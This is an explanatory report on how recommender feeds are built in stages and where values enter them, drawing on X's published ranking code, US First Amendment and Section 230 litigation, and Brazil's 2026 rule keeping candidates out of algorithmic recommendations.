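# Where values enter recommender systems: candidate generation, relevance scoring and re-ranking

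## How a recommendation feed is put together

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user, often without a search query. The items can be posts, videos, songs, news stories, products or job openings, and they usually reach the user as a list, or feed. A search engine starts from words the user has typed, and its results vary much less from person to person. A recommender uses other evidence, such as what the user watched or liked before, which accounts they follow, the time of day and the video now playing. For some kinds of item, search cannot replace a recommender. As Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, readers cannot search for a news event they have not yet heard of.

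A platform holds far more material than anyone could view. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article about authenticity online, describes recommenders as engines that determine what users see first and next. The recommender fills the feed, while the platform's other algorithms do jobs such as analysing text or tagging images.

### Why the work happens in stages

Building a feed by scoring every item on a large platform with the best available model of the user's tastes would take too long. The biggest catalogues had grown to hundreds of millions of items by the 2010s, and a single ranking model cannot evaluate all of them for each request, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) observe in *Agentic AI*. If a model took a tenth of a millisecond to score one post for one user, an invented but modest figure, it would take a tenth of a second to score a thousand posts and nearly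 three hours to score a hundred million. More machines would shorten the wait but increase the cost, and the LinkedIn feed alone receives several thousand requests per second, according to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025).

Engineers filter items in stages, using very little computation on each item at first and much more on each of the few that remain. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), by the e-commerce recommendation team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, gives typical proportions: the first stage selects thousands of candidates from a catalogue of about a billion, the second cuts these to hundreds, and the third puts the hundreds in order. The whole process finishes within a few hundred milliseconds. The first stage has to be especially quick. Meta's *SilverTorch* (2026) gives a limit of less than 100 milliseconds for narrowing millions of photos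 and videos to thousands. LinkedIn's engineers allow a few milliseconds to find 2,000 candidates. Their 2025 text gives the size of the pool as hundreds of millions of items, while the conference version of the same paper gives it as several million.

The first stage uses little compute, and it should let in some dull items rather than miss good ones. A better model will later move the dull items down the list, but no later stage can recover an item that the first one missed. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a preference for recall, the share of all relevant items that a stage retrieves, over precision, the share of retrieved items that are relevant.

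### One request, from the whole stock to the screen

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. X (2026) describes the feed as a mix of in-network posts, from accounts the user follows, and out-of-network posts, from accounts the user does not follow. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, ranks both kinds together. In mid-August 2026 the company released more of its ranking and filtering code (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, 2026). The counts for X below come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose author traced the code with the help of AI.

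**Eligibility rules.** An eligibility rule bars an item from recommendation, to everyone or to some users, whatever its score. Engineers can apply these rules at several stages. In the general design that Stray and colleagues describe, moderation removes items that break the platform's policies before any request arrives. Rules that depend on the user can run only after a request arrives. Google's course page *Recommendation systems overview* places the removal of items the user has explicitly disliked in the last step. X also runs visibility checks after ranking, and it applies more of them to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

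**Candidate generation.** This stage uses the user's history and the context of the request to select items that might suit the user from the full stock, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. X gathers a few thousand posts from several sources. One source keeps recent posts from followed accounts in memory, while another finds promising posts elsewhere on the network by comparing learned numerical descriptions of users and posts.

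**Relevance scoring.** The software takes one candidate at a time, together with the user and the context, and produces a single number. Raja and colleagues write this number as *s(u, i)*, the score of item *i* for user *u*, with no term for any other item. Because the pool is now small, the model can use dozens or hundreds of facts about the item, the user and how they fit together. X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as how likely this user is to like it, reply to it or block its author, and another step combines them into the score.

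JOPR found that X's model prevents candidate posts from affecting each other's scores, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. The system can therefore store up to 750 posts with positive scores after a fresh request and, for the next three minutes, build a new feed from them without repeating the retrieval or scoring.

**Re-ranking.** The last stage turns the top of the scored list into the list the user sees, and may reorder or remove items. It is normally the only stage that evaluates the list as a whole. This makes it possible to check, for example, whether there are too many posts in a row from one author, which can't be determined by scoring each post separately.

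This comparison comes so late because it takes a lot of computation. There are more than eleven billion ways to fill six places in order from fifty candidates, and the number grows rapidly with a larger pool. *From Generation to Consumption* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround in which one program proposes a handful of lists, another predicts how well each whole list will do, and the user gets the list with the best prediction. The paper itself concerns Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform where a list holds up to six videos.

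At X, the step that spreads out similar posts covers about the top 150. The ranking then keeps 50 posts, 15 more than the user receives, so that there are spares to replace any that the late visibility checks remove. The software that inserts advertisements may still move posts so that an advertisement sits next to suitable material.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out | Items left, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
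| Eligibility rules | The whole stock, or a list already made | Items that may appear | Millions to billions, when applied first |
| Candidate generation | Stock, user, context | A pool of possible items | A few hundred to a few thousand |
| Relevance scoring | One candidate at a time, user, context | One number per candidate | The top of the list (about 150 at X) goes on to comparison |
| Re-ranking | The top items together, with their scores | The final list | 6 at Kuaishou, about 10 in Google's outline, 35 at X after the last checks |

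This normal pattern has exceptions. For example, X's published code contains an alternative mode that scores each post relative to the average of its batch, though the company has it switched off. Engineers also call candidate generation "retrieval" or "matching", and often call relevance scoring "ranking" or "fine-ranking".

### From YouTube in 2016 to the present

The best-known early description of such a system at full scale is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016). One model selected hundreds of videos from millions, and a second scored each one. In their abstract, Covington, Adams and Sargin call this the "classic two-stage" arrangement of information retrieval. Their contribution was to show it working with large neural networks on a very large site.

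The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a contemporary summary, describes the two models. The first learned to predict which video a user would watch next from the user's history. The second predicted how long the user would watch a video, using hundreds of facts about the video and the user's relation to it. The engineers preferred watch time to clicks because ranking by clicks often promoted videos with misleading titles, which people opened and then abandoned.

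The models inside the stages have changed a great deal in ten years, but the stages have lasted. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues still described matching, ranking and re-ranking as the typical process, and in September 2026 *OneTrans-V2* stated that modern industrial systems operate as a cascade of this kind. *OmniPreRank*, from November 2026, concerns pre-ranking, an additional stage that reduces the number of candidates before the model that needs the most computation scores them. The main rival design replaces the whole cascade with one model that generates recommendations directly. ByteDance's team knew of this design but kept the stages, arguing that good ranking relies on detailed facts about each candidate that the single model leaves out.

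### Engagement, predictions, metrics and tests

Most recommenders have some form of engagement at their core. Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviour that arises in the normal course of using a platform and that is "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders". This is more precise than the ordinary business sense, which is roughly that people keep coming back to a product. Under their definition, likes, replies, purchases and viewing time all count as engagement. Survey answers and paid raters' judgements are non-engagement signals because they do not come from ordinary use of the platform. Many platforms include some of these signals in their scores as well.

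A model prediction is an estimate of what a user will do, such as a two per cent chance that they will reply to a particular post. A metric is a number computed from data to judge how a system is doing, such as the average number of replies per user per day. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the existing system or a changed one and compares the two groups' metrics.

Predictions and metrics may both concern replies, but the system uses a prediction to help place one post in one feed, while the company uses a metric to help decide whether to keep a change that affects millions of feeds. Engineers usually try a change on stored data first, then run an A/B test on a small group of users before releasing it more widely. The metrics are mostly proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the company or the user cares about.

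### Two meanings of "value"

Engineers and ethicists both write about value in recommender systems, but they mean different things by it. For engineers it is usually a number. The "list value" that Zhang and colleagues estimate is a figure for how users will respond to a list. Brown reproduces a simplified "value model" from an earlier explainer, a scoring formula that adds points for predicted likes, comments and shares and subtracts points for probable clickbait. Sometimes the number is an amount of money, as when ByteDance's team reports that its new system raised gross merchandise value, the total price of the goods sold, by 9.74 per cent. In the definition of engagement quoted above, value means a benefit to somebody.

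Ethicists use the word "value" differently. Stray and colleagues adopt a definition from the study of technology design, in which values are "what a person or group of people consider important in life". From here on, this report uses "value" only in that sense and calls the engineers' numbers scores, predictions or metrics. A platform goal is an outcome that the operator wants its recommender to bring about, such as revenue or returning users. A value and a platform goal can both favor the same kind of feed. For example, a reader may think it important to hear from several sides of a dispute, and the company may want a varied feed because people tend to stay longer with one.

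Stray and colleagues compiled a list of 32 values relevant to recommender systems from four earlier collections and a workshop of about forty people, almost all based in the United States. They grouped the values under six themes: usefulness (which includes the user's control over the feed), well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and broader societal values such as environmental sustainability. They did not think a complete list was possible, and they did not expect the values to be consistent with one another. Free expression can conflict with safety when what one person wants to say makes another feel threatened. Privacy can conflict with usefulness because a platform that respects privacy will not try to infer whether a user has a particular disease, even though early information might have helped that user.

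## What it means for a value to be built into a ranking system

The claim that a recommender embeds values can be modest or ambitious. The modest claim is that the system contains decision points whose options favour different values. A decision point is a place where a designer could defensibly have made another choice that would have shown users different items. The ambitious claim is that designers aimed at a particular value and built a system that serves it. Evidence for the modest claim does not establish the ambitious one, because a feed can have many decision points without serving anything its designers cared about.

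### Intended, embodied and realised values

Philosophers of technology distinguish the values that designers intend, the values that a design embodies, and the values that people realise when they use it. On one account, a design embodies a value if its designers built it for the sake of that value and proper use promotes the value because they designed it that way. This excludes designs that fail to promote the value their designers intended and designs that promote a value only by accident.

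An invented feed shows how the values designers intend, the values a design embodies and the values users end up with can differ. A social network wants to encourage friendship and civil discussion, so its engineers rank friends' posts by how likely the user is to comment on them. In ordinary use, people do talk more with their friends. But the ranking gives insults and congratulations equal weight, so it does nothing for civility. Then users discover that a prize draw that says "comment yes to enter" outranks every other post, and within months the feed is mostly prize draws. The design embodies friendship, one of the two values its designers intended, but users end up with neither.

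The two failures need different fixes. The prize draws come from a use nobody planned for, and the company might stop them with a rule while leaving the ranking unchanged. The missing civility is a design fault, because users are commenting as the engineers expected. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found a significant gap between intended, embodied and realised values in AI systems generally. For instance, explanations of a system's output can lead people to believe, without justification, that the system is trustworthy.

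Awkwardly for recommenders, the account implies that a feed which regularly steers people towards hostile material does not embody hostility if nobody designed it to do so. Dropping the requirement of intention would avoid this, but then a system would embody every use anyone could make of it, including abuse. Defenders of the account answer that operators who know of a regular harm have a duty to redesign the feed, and that if they leave it alone, it fails to embody the opposite, positive value. That seems right about blame, but it is less help in finding where in the software the hostility comes from. The modest claim suits that purpose better because a decision point requires an available alternative, not a motive.

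### Hard cases for the test

A recommender system needs some limit on response time, but the exact figure is a choice. A team that allowed the first stage 150 milliseconds, instead of Meta's 100, could run a retrieval model that needs more computation and would find somewhat different candidates. Since a company could defend either figure, the limit is a decision point, even if the people who set it were thinking only about speed and cost.

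A software bug also changes what people see, but it isn't a decision point, because a decision point needs at least two defensible options. If an error drops every post written in Thai from the candidate pool, nobody could defend that outcome as reasonable. Once an engineer reports the error, the team does face a decision point, because it can defend several answers to how soon to fix the error and what other work to delay, and its choice affects Thai speakers' feeds.

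Patterns that a model learns from data are harder to locate because no line of code contains them. Suppose a model learns that a user often replies to angry posts, and angry posts rise in that user's feed. Engineers influenced this pattern, without choosing it, when they chose what the model would learn from. Zhao, in *TikTok After Moody*, a legal note on the litigation described below, identifies two main levers: the input data and the objective function, the quantity that the model is trained to maximise. A model trained to predict which posts people save might have learned a different pattern. After training, the company also decides whether to look for such patterns and whether to correct them. Sometimes these later decisions are the only ones available, since any competent model will learn, for example, that people prefer posts in languages they can read, whatever reasonable data and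 objective its designers pick.

A default that nobody touched passes the test if someone could have changed it with visible results. Leaving X's batch-relative scoring off shapes the feed as much as turning it on would. But an untouched default is weak evidence of intention, since the engineer may never have looked at it. Defaults can also be set by law. A 2024 California statute requires platforms to let parents limit a child's daily time on a personalised feed, and sets the limit at one hour unless a verified parent changes it, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026).

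This test is broad enough to identify decision points almost everywhere. A choice can pass it without being wrong or even important. Whether it is either depends on how many items change places in the ranking, and which ones.

### The argument that feeds are neutral

Many people nevertheless think of a personalised feed as neutral. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The feed only predicts what users will do.
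2. What users do shows what they want.
3. Therefore, the feed adds no values of its own.

The trouble with premise 1 is that a model makes many predictions about each post, and someone must decide how much weight to give each one. The simplified formula that Brown reproduces gives one point for a predicted like, three for a comment and ten for a share, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one post has a 30 per cent chance of a like, 2 per cent of a comment and 1 per cent of a share, while a second has chances of 10, 5 and 3 per cent. The second post scores higher, by 0.55 to 0.46. If all three actions count equally, the first scores higher, by 0.33 to 0.18, although the predictions are the same. The formula also deducts points for clickbait, which is a judgement about the item rather than a prediction about the user.

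Engineers can fit the weights to data instead of picking them by hand, for example by finding the weights that best predict whether users come back next month. Defenders of neutrality can point to this method, and it does remove many arbitrary choices. But someone still has to choose that target over others, such as whether users come back tomorrow or whether they are glad of the visit a year later.

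Premise 1 is also weak because a feed affects the behaviour it predicts. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which people's behaviour becomes data that trains the algorithm, which then determines what people can react to next. Lerman illustrates this with the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists from a list ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but a song's popularity varied widely between groups with identical settings, and its quality, as measured in a control condition, poorly predicted its success. Every ordering influences people, including a plain chronological one, so influence alone does not show that a feed favours any value, but it does show that a feed does more than predict.

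Against premise 2, Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, for things people spontaneously want, and second-order desires, about what to want. Someone who watches gambling clips every night may wish they didn't enjoy them, but the platform's logs record only the watching. Lerman gives a reason to expect the error to favour quick, emotional reactions over considered judgements. The reactions are more frequent and more alike from person to person, so a model trained for accuracy will tend to learn them.

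The best defence of ranking by engagement is that the alternatives are worse. Watching takes time, whereas answering a survey takes almost no effort, and a company that overrides people's choices with its own guess about what they really want is treating them as children. How well engagement tracks what users care about is partly an empirical question, and Lerman cites work that found it unreliable. But the defence also rests on the view that people's own choices should prevail over other people's opinions of those choices. That view is respectable, and it is itself a value, since Stray and colleagues include agency and autonomy in their list.

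Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that giving people what they want favours no value over another. But a feed that served only its users' wants would put usefulness ahead of accuracy and ahead of the safety of people who never open the app. An operator may think those priorities are right, but they are still priorities. The neutrality argument therefore supports only the smaller claim that a company can run such a feed without holding any opinion about particular posts.

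### The same dispute in American courts

That smaller claim matters a lot in the United States, where the sides have often swapped positions, with governments calling the feed a neutral mechanism and companies insisting that it carries their values. Two laws explain the reversal. The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech, so a platform benefits if its feed counts as its own expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for information that someone else provided, so a platform sued over harm benefits if its feed counts only as other people's posts.

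The leading First Amendment case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate and present posts. The majority reasoned that compiling and curating other people's speech is itself protected expression. In a footnote, it declined to address feeds that respond solely to how users act online, "without any regard to independent content standards", which is the kind of feed the neutrality argument describes. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ for an algorithm that automatically shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

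Less than two months later, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, applied *Moody* to Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024). TikTok's feed had recommended a video of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died after imitating it. A trial court had dismissed her mother's lawsuit, but the Third Circuit revived it. The court reasoned that a curated feed is the platform's own speech under *Moody*, and that Section 230 protects only information from others, so it does not protect TikTok's recommendation.

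The ruling is narrower than it looks. At that stage the Third Circuit had to take the mother's allegations as true, and TikTok conceded that the algorithm she described was indistinguishable from those in *Moody* and did not respond solely to user behaviour. The judges therefore did not need to consider a feed that responded solely to user behaviour. They also did not decide what would have followed if the girl had found the video by searching for it.

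Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, objects to this inference, arguing that a platform's right to arrange other people's posts does not make each post the platform's own speech under a separate statute. The objection has weight, though the mother's claim concerned the recommendation as well as the video. A New York appeals court reached the opposite result in 2025, voting three to two to dismiss lawsuits that blamed social media companies for the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. It relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment (Goldman, *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*).

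State governments have meanwhile made use of the question that *Moody* left open. By Zhao's count, at least ten attorneys general have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss their lawsuits. Some of the judges relied on the footnote, while others said that features such as endless scrolling do harm whatever the videos contain. Zhao proposes that a recommender is expressive only if it ranks items by features of the items themselves, and not just by the history of who watched and liked them. Illinois alleges that TikTok uses only that history. Few real systems are likely to do so, since even YouTube's 2016 model used facts about the videos. Zhao also cites the legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, who put the number of algorithms within the exception at "probably close to nil".

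The fullest treatment so far comes from California, where a 2024 statute also bars platforms from knowingly giving minors a personalised feed without parental consent. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely upheld the law against a challenge by NetChoice, the platforms' trade association. The court said *Moody* had "left open the outer limits" of which feeds are expressive, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*. Because whether a feed was expressive depended on how it worked, Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately and supplied engineers' descriptions of their systems.

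On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila used those descriptions against the companies. PPC Land reports that he found each company first removes posts that break its rules, then ranks the rest by predictions such as the probability that a user will like a post or watch it to the end. He held that the removal is expressive, because people write the rules and the rules carry moral judgements, but that the ranking is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. TikTok had argued that its feed conveys the message "this content is consistent with our values", and the companies pointed out that engineers choose what to optimise. The judge answered that choosing to maximise engagement does not, on its own, convey a message.

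The judge's ruling treats the eligibility rules as expression but not relevance scoring. That distinction is hard to defend as engineering, because a platform that dislikes clickbait can apply the same policy by barring it outright or by subtracting points for it in the score, as Brown's formula does. The judge may be right about the law on engagement, but he hasn't shown that the ranking is free of values. A ranking can favour something without expressing an opinion, just as a shop favours impulse buying by putting sweets beside the till.

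Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, attacks the ruling for protecting the decision to block a post but not the decision to recommend one. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, explains a different argument from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law violates teenagers' own First Amendment rights.

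Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) points out that if the ranking reflects users' own interests, Section 230 ought to cover it. Judge Davila did not address that statute. In April 2026 two Ninth Circuit judges wrote separately in *Doe v. Meta Platforms* to support a reading that, in Calvert's view, would remove much of the statute's protection for personalised algorithms. In August the same court let about 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without deciding the Section 230 question, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). Platforms could therefore lose under both laws, based on contradictory descriptions of the feed.

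The platforms have appealed Judge Davila's decision, and he has refused to suspend enforcement in the meantime. California filed its brief with the Ninth Circuit in early October 2026 (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). Meta has also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let a similar addiction case go ahead (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026). That request could bring the question in the *Moody* footnote back before the justices.

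## Candidate generation: what can be shown at all

Two mechanisms determine which posts enter the candidate pool. Retrieval software selects posts that seem to suit the user, and eligibility rules exclude posts whether or not they suit the user.

### Retrieval with two towers

Many large platforms retrieve candidates with a two-tower model, a pair of neural networks that engineers train together. The user tower turns what the platform knows about a user into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the item tower turns each item into a vector of the same length. To estimate how well a user and an item fit, the software takes the dot product of their vectors. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results:

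**u · v** = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The small demonstration model that X released in May 2026 uses vectors of 256 numbers, and nobody can interpret any one of them on its own. For a simpler example, suppose there are only two numbers, and the first tracks football and the second cooking. A user with the vector (0.9, 0.2) mostly likes football. The invented items below compete for two places in the pool.

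| Item | Vector | Dot product | Dot product with both vectors scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | (0.8, 0.0) | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Guide to food at football grounds | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Bread recipe | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Viral clip | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.84 |

With a plain dot product, the viral clip comes first because its vector is long, even though it points less towards football than the food guide's does. Training tends to give popular items long vectors because a long vector raises the predicted fit for many users. If engineers scale every vector to the same length, only direction counts, and the guide takes the clip's place. Engineers use both versions and usually pick whichever predicts better, but the choice also affects how much popularity counts.

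The item tower does not take the user as an input, so the platform can compute item vectors before any request arrives. This makes the method fast but crude, because the model can relate a user to an item only through one dot product.

Even so, a hundred million dot products per request would take too long, so engineers build an index that groups similar vectors. Suppose the index divides a hundred million posts into 10,000 groups of 10,000. The software compares the user's vector with the centre of every group, picks the 20 closest groups and searches only those, which takes 210,000 comparisons instead of 100 million. This method, called approximate nearest-neighbour search, returns most of the closest items but misses a good post in the twenty-first group. Searching more groups would find more of these posts but take more time.

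### What the towers learn from

Engineers train the towers on records of past behaviour. Each example pairs a user with an item that the user engaged with, and training adjusts both networks so that this item's dot product rises relative to those of other items. The usual formula for the probability that user *u* picks item *i* is

P(i | u) = exp(**u · v**ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(**u · v**ⱼ)

where exp turns any score into a positive number and the sum runs over all the items in the comparison.

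The designers of a retrieval model decide which behaviour it learns from. Covington, Adams and Sargin trained YouTube's 2016 retrieval model on videos that people had finished watching. They gave every user the same number of training examples so that a small group of very active viewers would not dominate. They also included videos watched on other websites, because it would have been hard for new videos to surface if the model had been trained only on its own recommendations. A different choice on any of these points would have changed which videos the model retrieved.

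Popularity also affects training through sampling. Adding up the scores of every item takes too long, so engineers compare the chosen item with a sample, often the items that other users in the same batch of examples chose. Popular items appear in these samples more often, so training pushes their scores down more often. *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, by Yi and colleagues at Google (2019), corrected for this by subtracting the logarithm of each item's frequency from its score during training.

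With the correction, the model estimates how likely the user is to choose the item, rather than something closer to how much more this user likes the item than other people do. Suppose a hit accounts for 1 per cent of all plays on a music service and 2 per cent of one listener's plays, while a folk song accounts for 0.01 per cent of all plays and 0.5 per cent of the listener's. The corrected model ranks the hit higher because it makes up more of the listener's plays. The uncorrected model ranks the folk song higher because the listener plays it at fifty times the general rate, and the hit at only twice. Yi and colleagues were right to call the effect a statistical bias, but a music service cannot decide from statistics whether it ought to favour hits.

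New items are a problem for any model that learns from behaviour. A model that identifies a post only by its number has no information about it until people react, whereas one that reads the text can produce a useful vector for it immediately. LinkedIn's engineers fine-tuned a language model to produce vectors for both members and posts from text. They reported significant gains among newer members, who often have few connections whose posts the feed could show.

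Engineers judge retrieval mainly by recall. They hide some of users' past engagements from the system, run the search, and count how many of the hidden items turn up in the pool. If eight out of ten do, recall is 80 per cent. But people can engage only with items they saw, and the old system chose many of those. If a new retrieval method finds good items that the old one ignored, recall doesn't count them. Teams tend to try changes on stored data first, so such a method may never reach an A/B test.

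### Where X's candidates come from

X draws candidates from several sources that select posts in different ways. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the August 2026 release, names Thunder, Phoenix and SimClusters. Thunder returns only in-network posts, which come from accounts the viewer follows. Phoenix includes a two-tower model that searches posts from the whole platform. codepointer (2026), in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, observed that Phoenix could also return posts from followed accounts in the January 2026 version of the code.

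SimClusters, which Twitter's engineers described in 2020, sorts accounts into communities according to who follows whom. Twitter counted about 145,000 of these communities in 2023. The software then represents each post by its current popularity within each community. A method like this can introduce a reader to jazz very well, but it does less for an unknown jazz musician whose posts aren't yet popular in any community.

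The mix of sources is also a decision point. A larger share for Thunder gives more weight to people's choices about whom to follow, while a larger share for the other two gives more weight to discovery and the company's guesses. In 2023 Twitter said that it gathered about 1,500 candidates per request and that followed accounts supplied, on average, half of the For You feed. The 2026 code limits how many posts each source can send, according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the gaps in the release, but these limits don't determine each source's share of the pool. If Thunder may send a thousand posts but the viewer follows ten accounts that have posted only thirty times between them, posts from strangers will fill nearly all of the pool.

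X did not publish the live retrieval server, Phoenix's trained parameters or its indexes, so outsiders can read the limits but cannot work out which posts Phoenix would find for a particular person.

Age limits also restrict the pool. Antipov reports that X discards posts older than 48 hours before ranking. JOPR found separate age limits in several of the paths by which posts enter the pool, and considers a single 48-hour cutoff too broad a description. Both could be right if 48 hours is the setting of one filter among several. Any short limit suits breaking news and topical jokes, but it works against people who open the app once a week and against careful explanations that take three days to reach readers. It also gives posts from small accounts little time to gain attention. At a later step, X boosts some posts by authors with few followers, but only if they are less than a day old and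 already in the pool.

### One post, two sets of rules

Many of X's eligibility rules carry out the user's instructions. The software drops posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted and posts containing muted words. It also drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and paywalled posts the user cannot open.

Other rules enforce the company's own standards. X attaches safety labels to posts and accounts for problems such as spam, malicious links, violent images, hate and impersonation. Depending on the labels, a separate visibility system then shows a post, hides it behind a warning or drops it. By JOPR's count, 26 of the visibility system's checks apply only when the viewer does not follow the author.

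As a result, X can show a post to the author's followers and withhold it from everyone else. Antipov lists suspected spam, malicious links and some kinds of sexual content among the categories that may be treated this way. The author still sees the post on their profile and gets reactions from regular readers, but stops gaining new readers. A label for breaking the civic integrity rules can restrict a post further, to the author's own page.

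JOPR attributes part of the difference to one of X's spam classifiers, which X tunes to catch as much spam as possible and which therefore flags more honest posts by mistake. As an invented example, suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest posts. If 50,000 posts in a million are spam, it flags 47,500 of them along with 19,000 honest posts, so more than a quarter of what it flags is honest. A reader who misses a stranger's honest post sees another post in its place and never knows. The author loses a whole audience, which for someone with no followers yet is nearly everyone who might have seen the post. It is reasonable to put the reader's protection first, especially since the reader never asked to hear from a stranger, but newcomers bear most of the resulting harm.

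Whom a company checks for spam matters as much as how strictly it checks. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), by the blogger Clayton Bax, examines the part of the August code that looks for coordinated spam in replies. When the software confirms a case, it sets the reply's ranking score to zero and adds a label that can limit the reply's visibility. But it skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also exempts replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score and from accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments, officials and multilateral organisations.

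The follower threshold, which is named "low blast radius" in the code, is easy to defend because spam under a little-read post reaches few people. The exemption for officials is harder to defend on those grounds, because a government account can flood a busy thread as easily as any other account. Bax calls both policy decisions rather than engineering ones. Both are also eligibility rules that favour some speakers without mentioning any opinion.

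Meta's published standards cover more matters of taste and quality. Facebook's Recommendation Guidelines, released in August 2020, listed material that users could post but that the company would try not to recommend, including clickbait and promotions for payday loans, vaping products and cosmetic procedures. TikTok protects users under 16 by keeping their videos out of its For You feed, which makes these users harder to find. X's list, in X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan for Brazil's electoral court, mainly covers violations of its rules, election interference, manipulated media, spam, and graphic or adult content. X Brasil rated the risk that recommendations would amplify harmful content as low, even before accounting for these controls.

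Meta has also applied an eligibility rule to politics. In February 2024 it announced that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political content from accounts people did not follow unless they opted in. Until Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, a campaigner's followers could see the same posts as before, but Meta would not help the campaigner find new followers among people who had not opted in.

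### Brazil's rule for candidates

In 2026 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court made a similar choice for the platforms. It requires any company with a recommender system to keep candidates' profiles and posts out of algorithmic distribution, according to The Brazilian Report (2026). On 16 August, the first day of the official campaign, X switched on a filter named Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which shows posts from a candidate's registered account in For You only to that candidate's followers. The posts stay on the candidates' profiles, and people can still search for them.

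The rule is meant to reduce the chance that companies' algorithms will treat political candidates unequally, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo* (2026). Brazilian electoral law treats campaign exposure as a limited resource that someone must account for, and a recommender provides it free of charge. Judge Renata Gil, the court's director of international affairs, told The Brazilian Report that the court does not interfere with voluntary choices, but that "what is artificial has no place in a system of voluntary, universal suffrage". Sarah B. Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called the filter censorship.

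The dispute is about whether being recommended is part of speaking or an extra service from the platform. Gil's answer depends on a clear distinction between the voluntary act of following and the artificial act of recommending. The distinction is less clear than that, because many people first follow an account after a feed has recommended it. But "censorship" is a strong word for a rule that removes nothing and lets anyone who wants a candidate's posts get all of them.

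A better objection is that the filter applies equally to all candidates but hurts newcomers more. A senator with three million followers can still reach them, while a first-time candidate with three hundred loses the cheapest way to find an audience. Brazilian law still lets campaigns pay for reach, but X bans political advertising in Brazil, so a newcomer on X has to rely on search and other people's posts. In the rule's favour, follower counts are public. Without the rule, a model that nobody outside the company can inspect would determine which candidates got free exposure, and it might have favoured the senator anyway.

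The rule also complicates a claim that X's subsidiary makes to the court in its compliance plan. The subsidiary says people can use the public code to verify that the recommender contains no explicit factors promoting or suppressing politics, but the election filter is an explicit factor that suppresses candidates' posts. X can soundly defend the filter on the grounds that the court demanded it and that it applies regardless of party, but that is different from claiming that no such factor exists.

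The rule proved difficult to enforce, as eligibility rules can be when they must cover every place where a platform makes suggestions. On 26 August, Jornal de Brasília reported that X had breached the rule and had then updated its algorithm to stop recommending candidates' profiles to users. Five days later, the newspaper's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026) reported that X had complained of gaps in the rule and asked for it to be suspended. Melo's *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação* (2026) reported that monitoring on voting day in October still found irregular political recommendations on platforms.

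### Unequal chances of entering the pool

Retrieval can also exclude people without any rule against them. Wang and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in the First Stage of Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, studied fairness between groups of items, such as songs by new and established artists. They found that existing retrieval methods can select a pool so unbalanced that no ranking of it would be fair.

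Suppose a model admits every song with an estimated relevance above 0.7, but underestimates songs by new artists by 0.2 because it has little data on them. An established artist's song then needs a true relevance above 0.7 to get in, while a new artist's song needs one above 0.9. The pool may contain hardly any new artists even if their songs are just as good.

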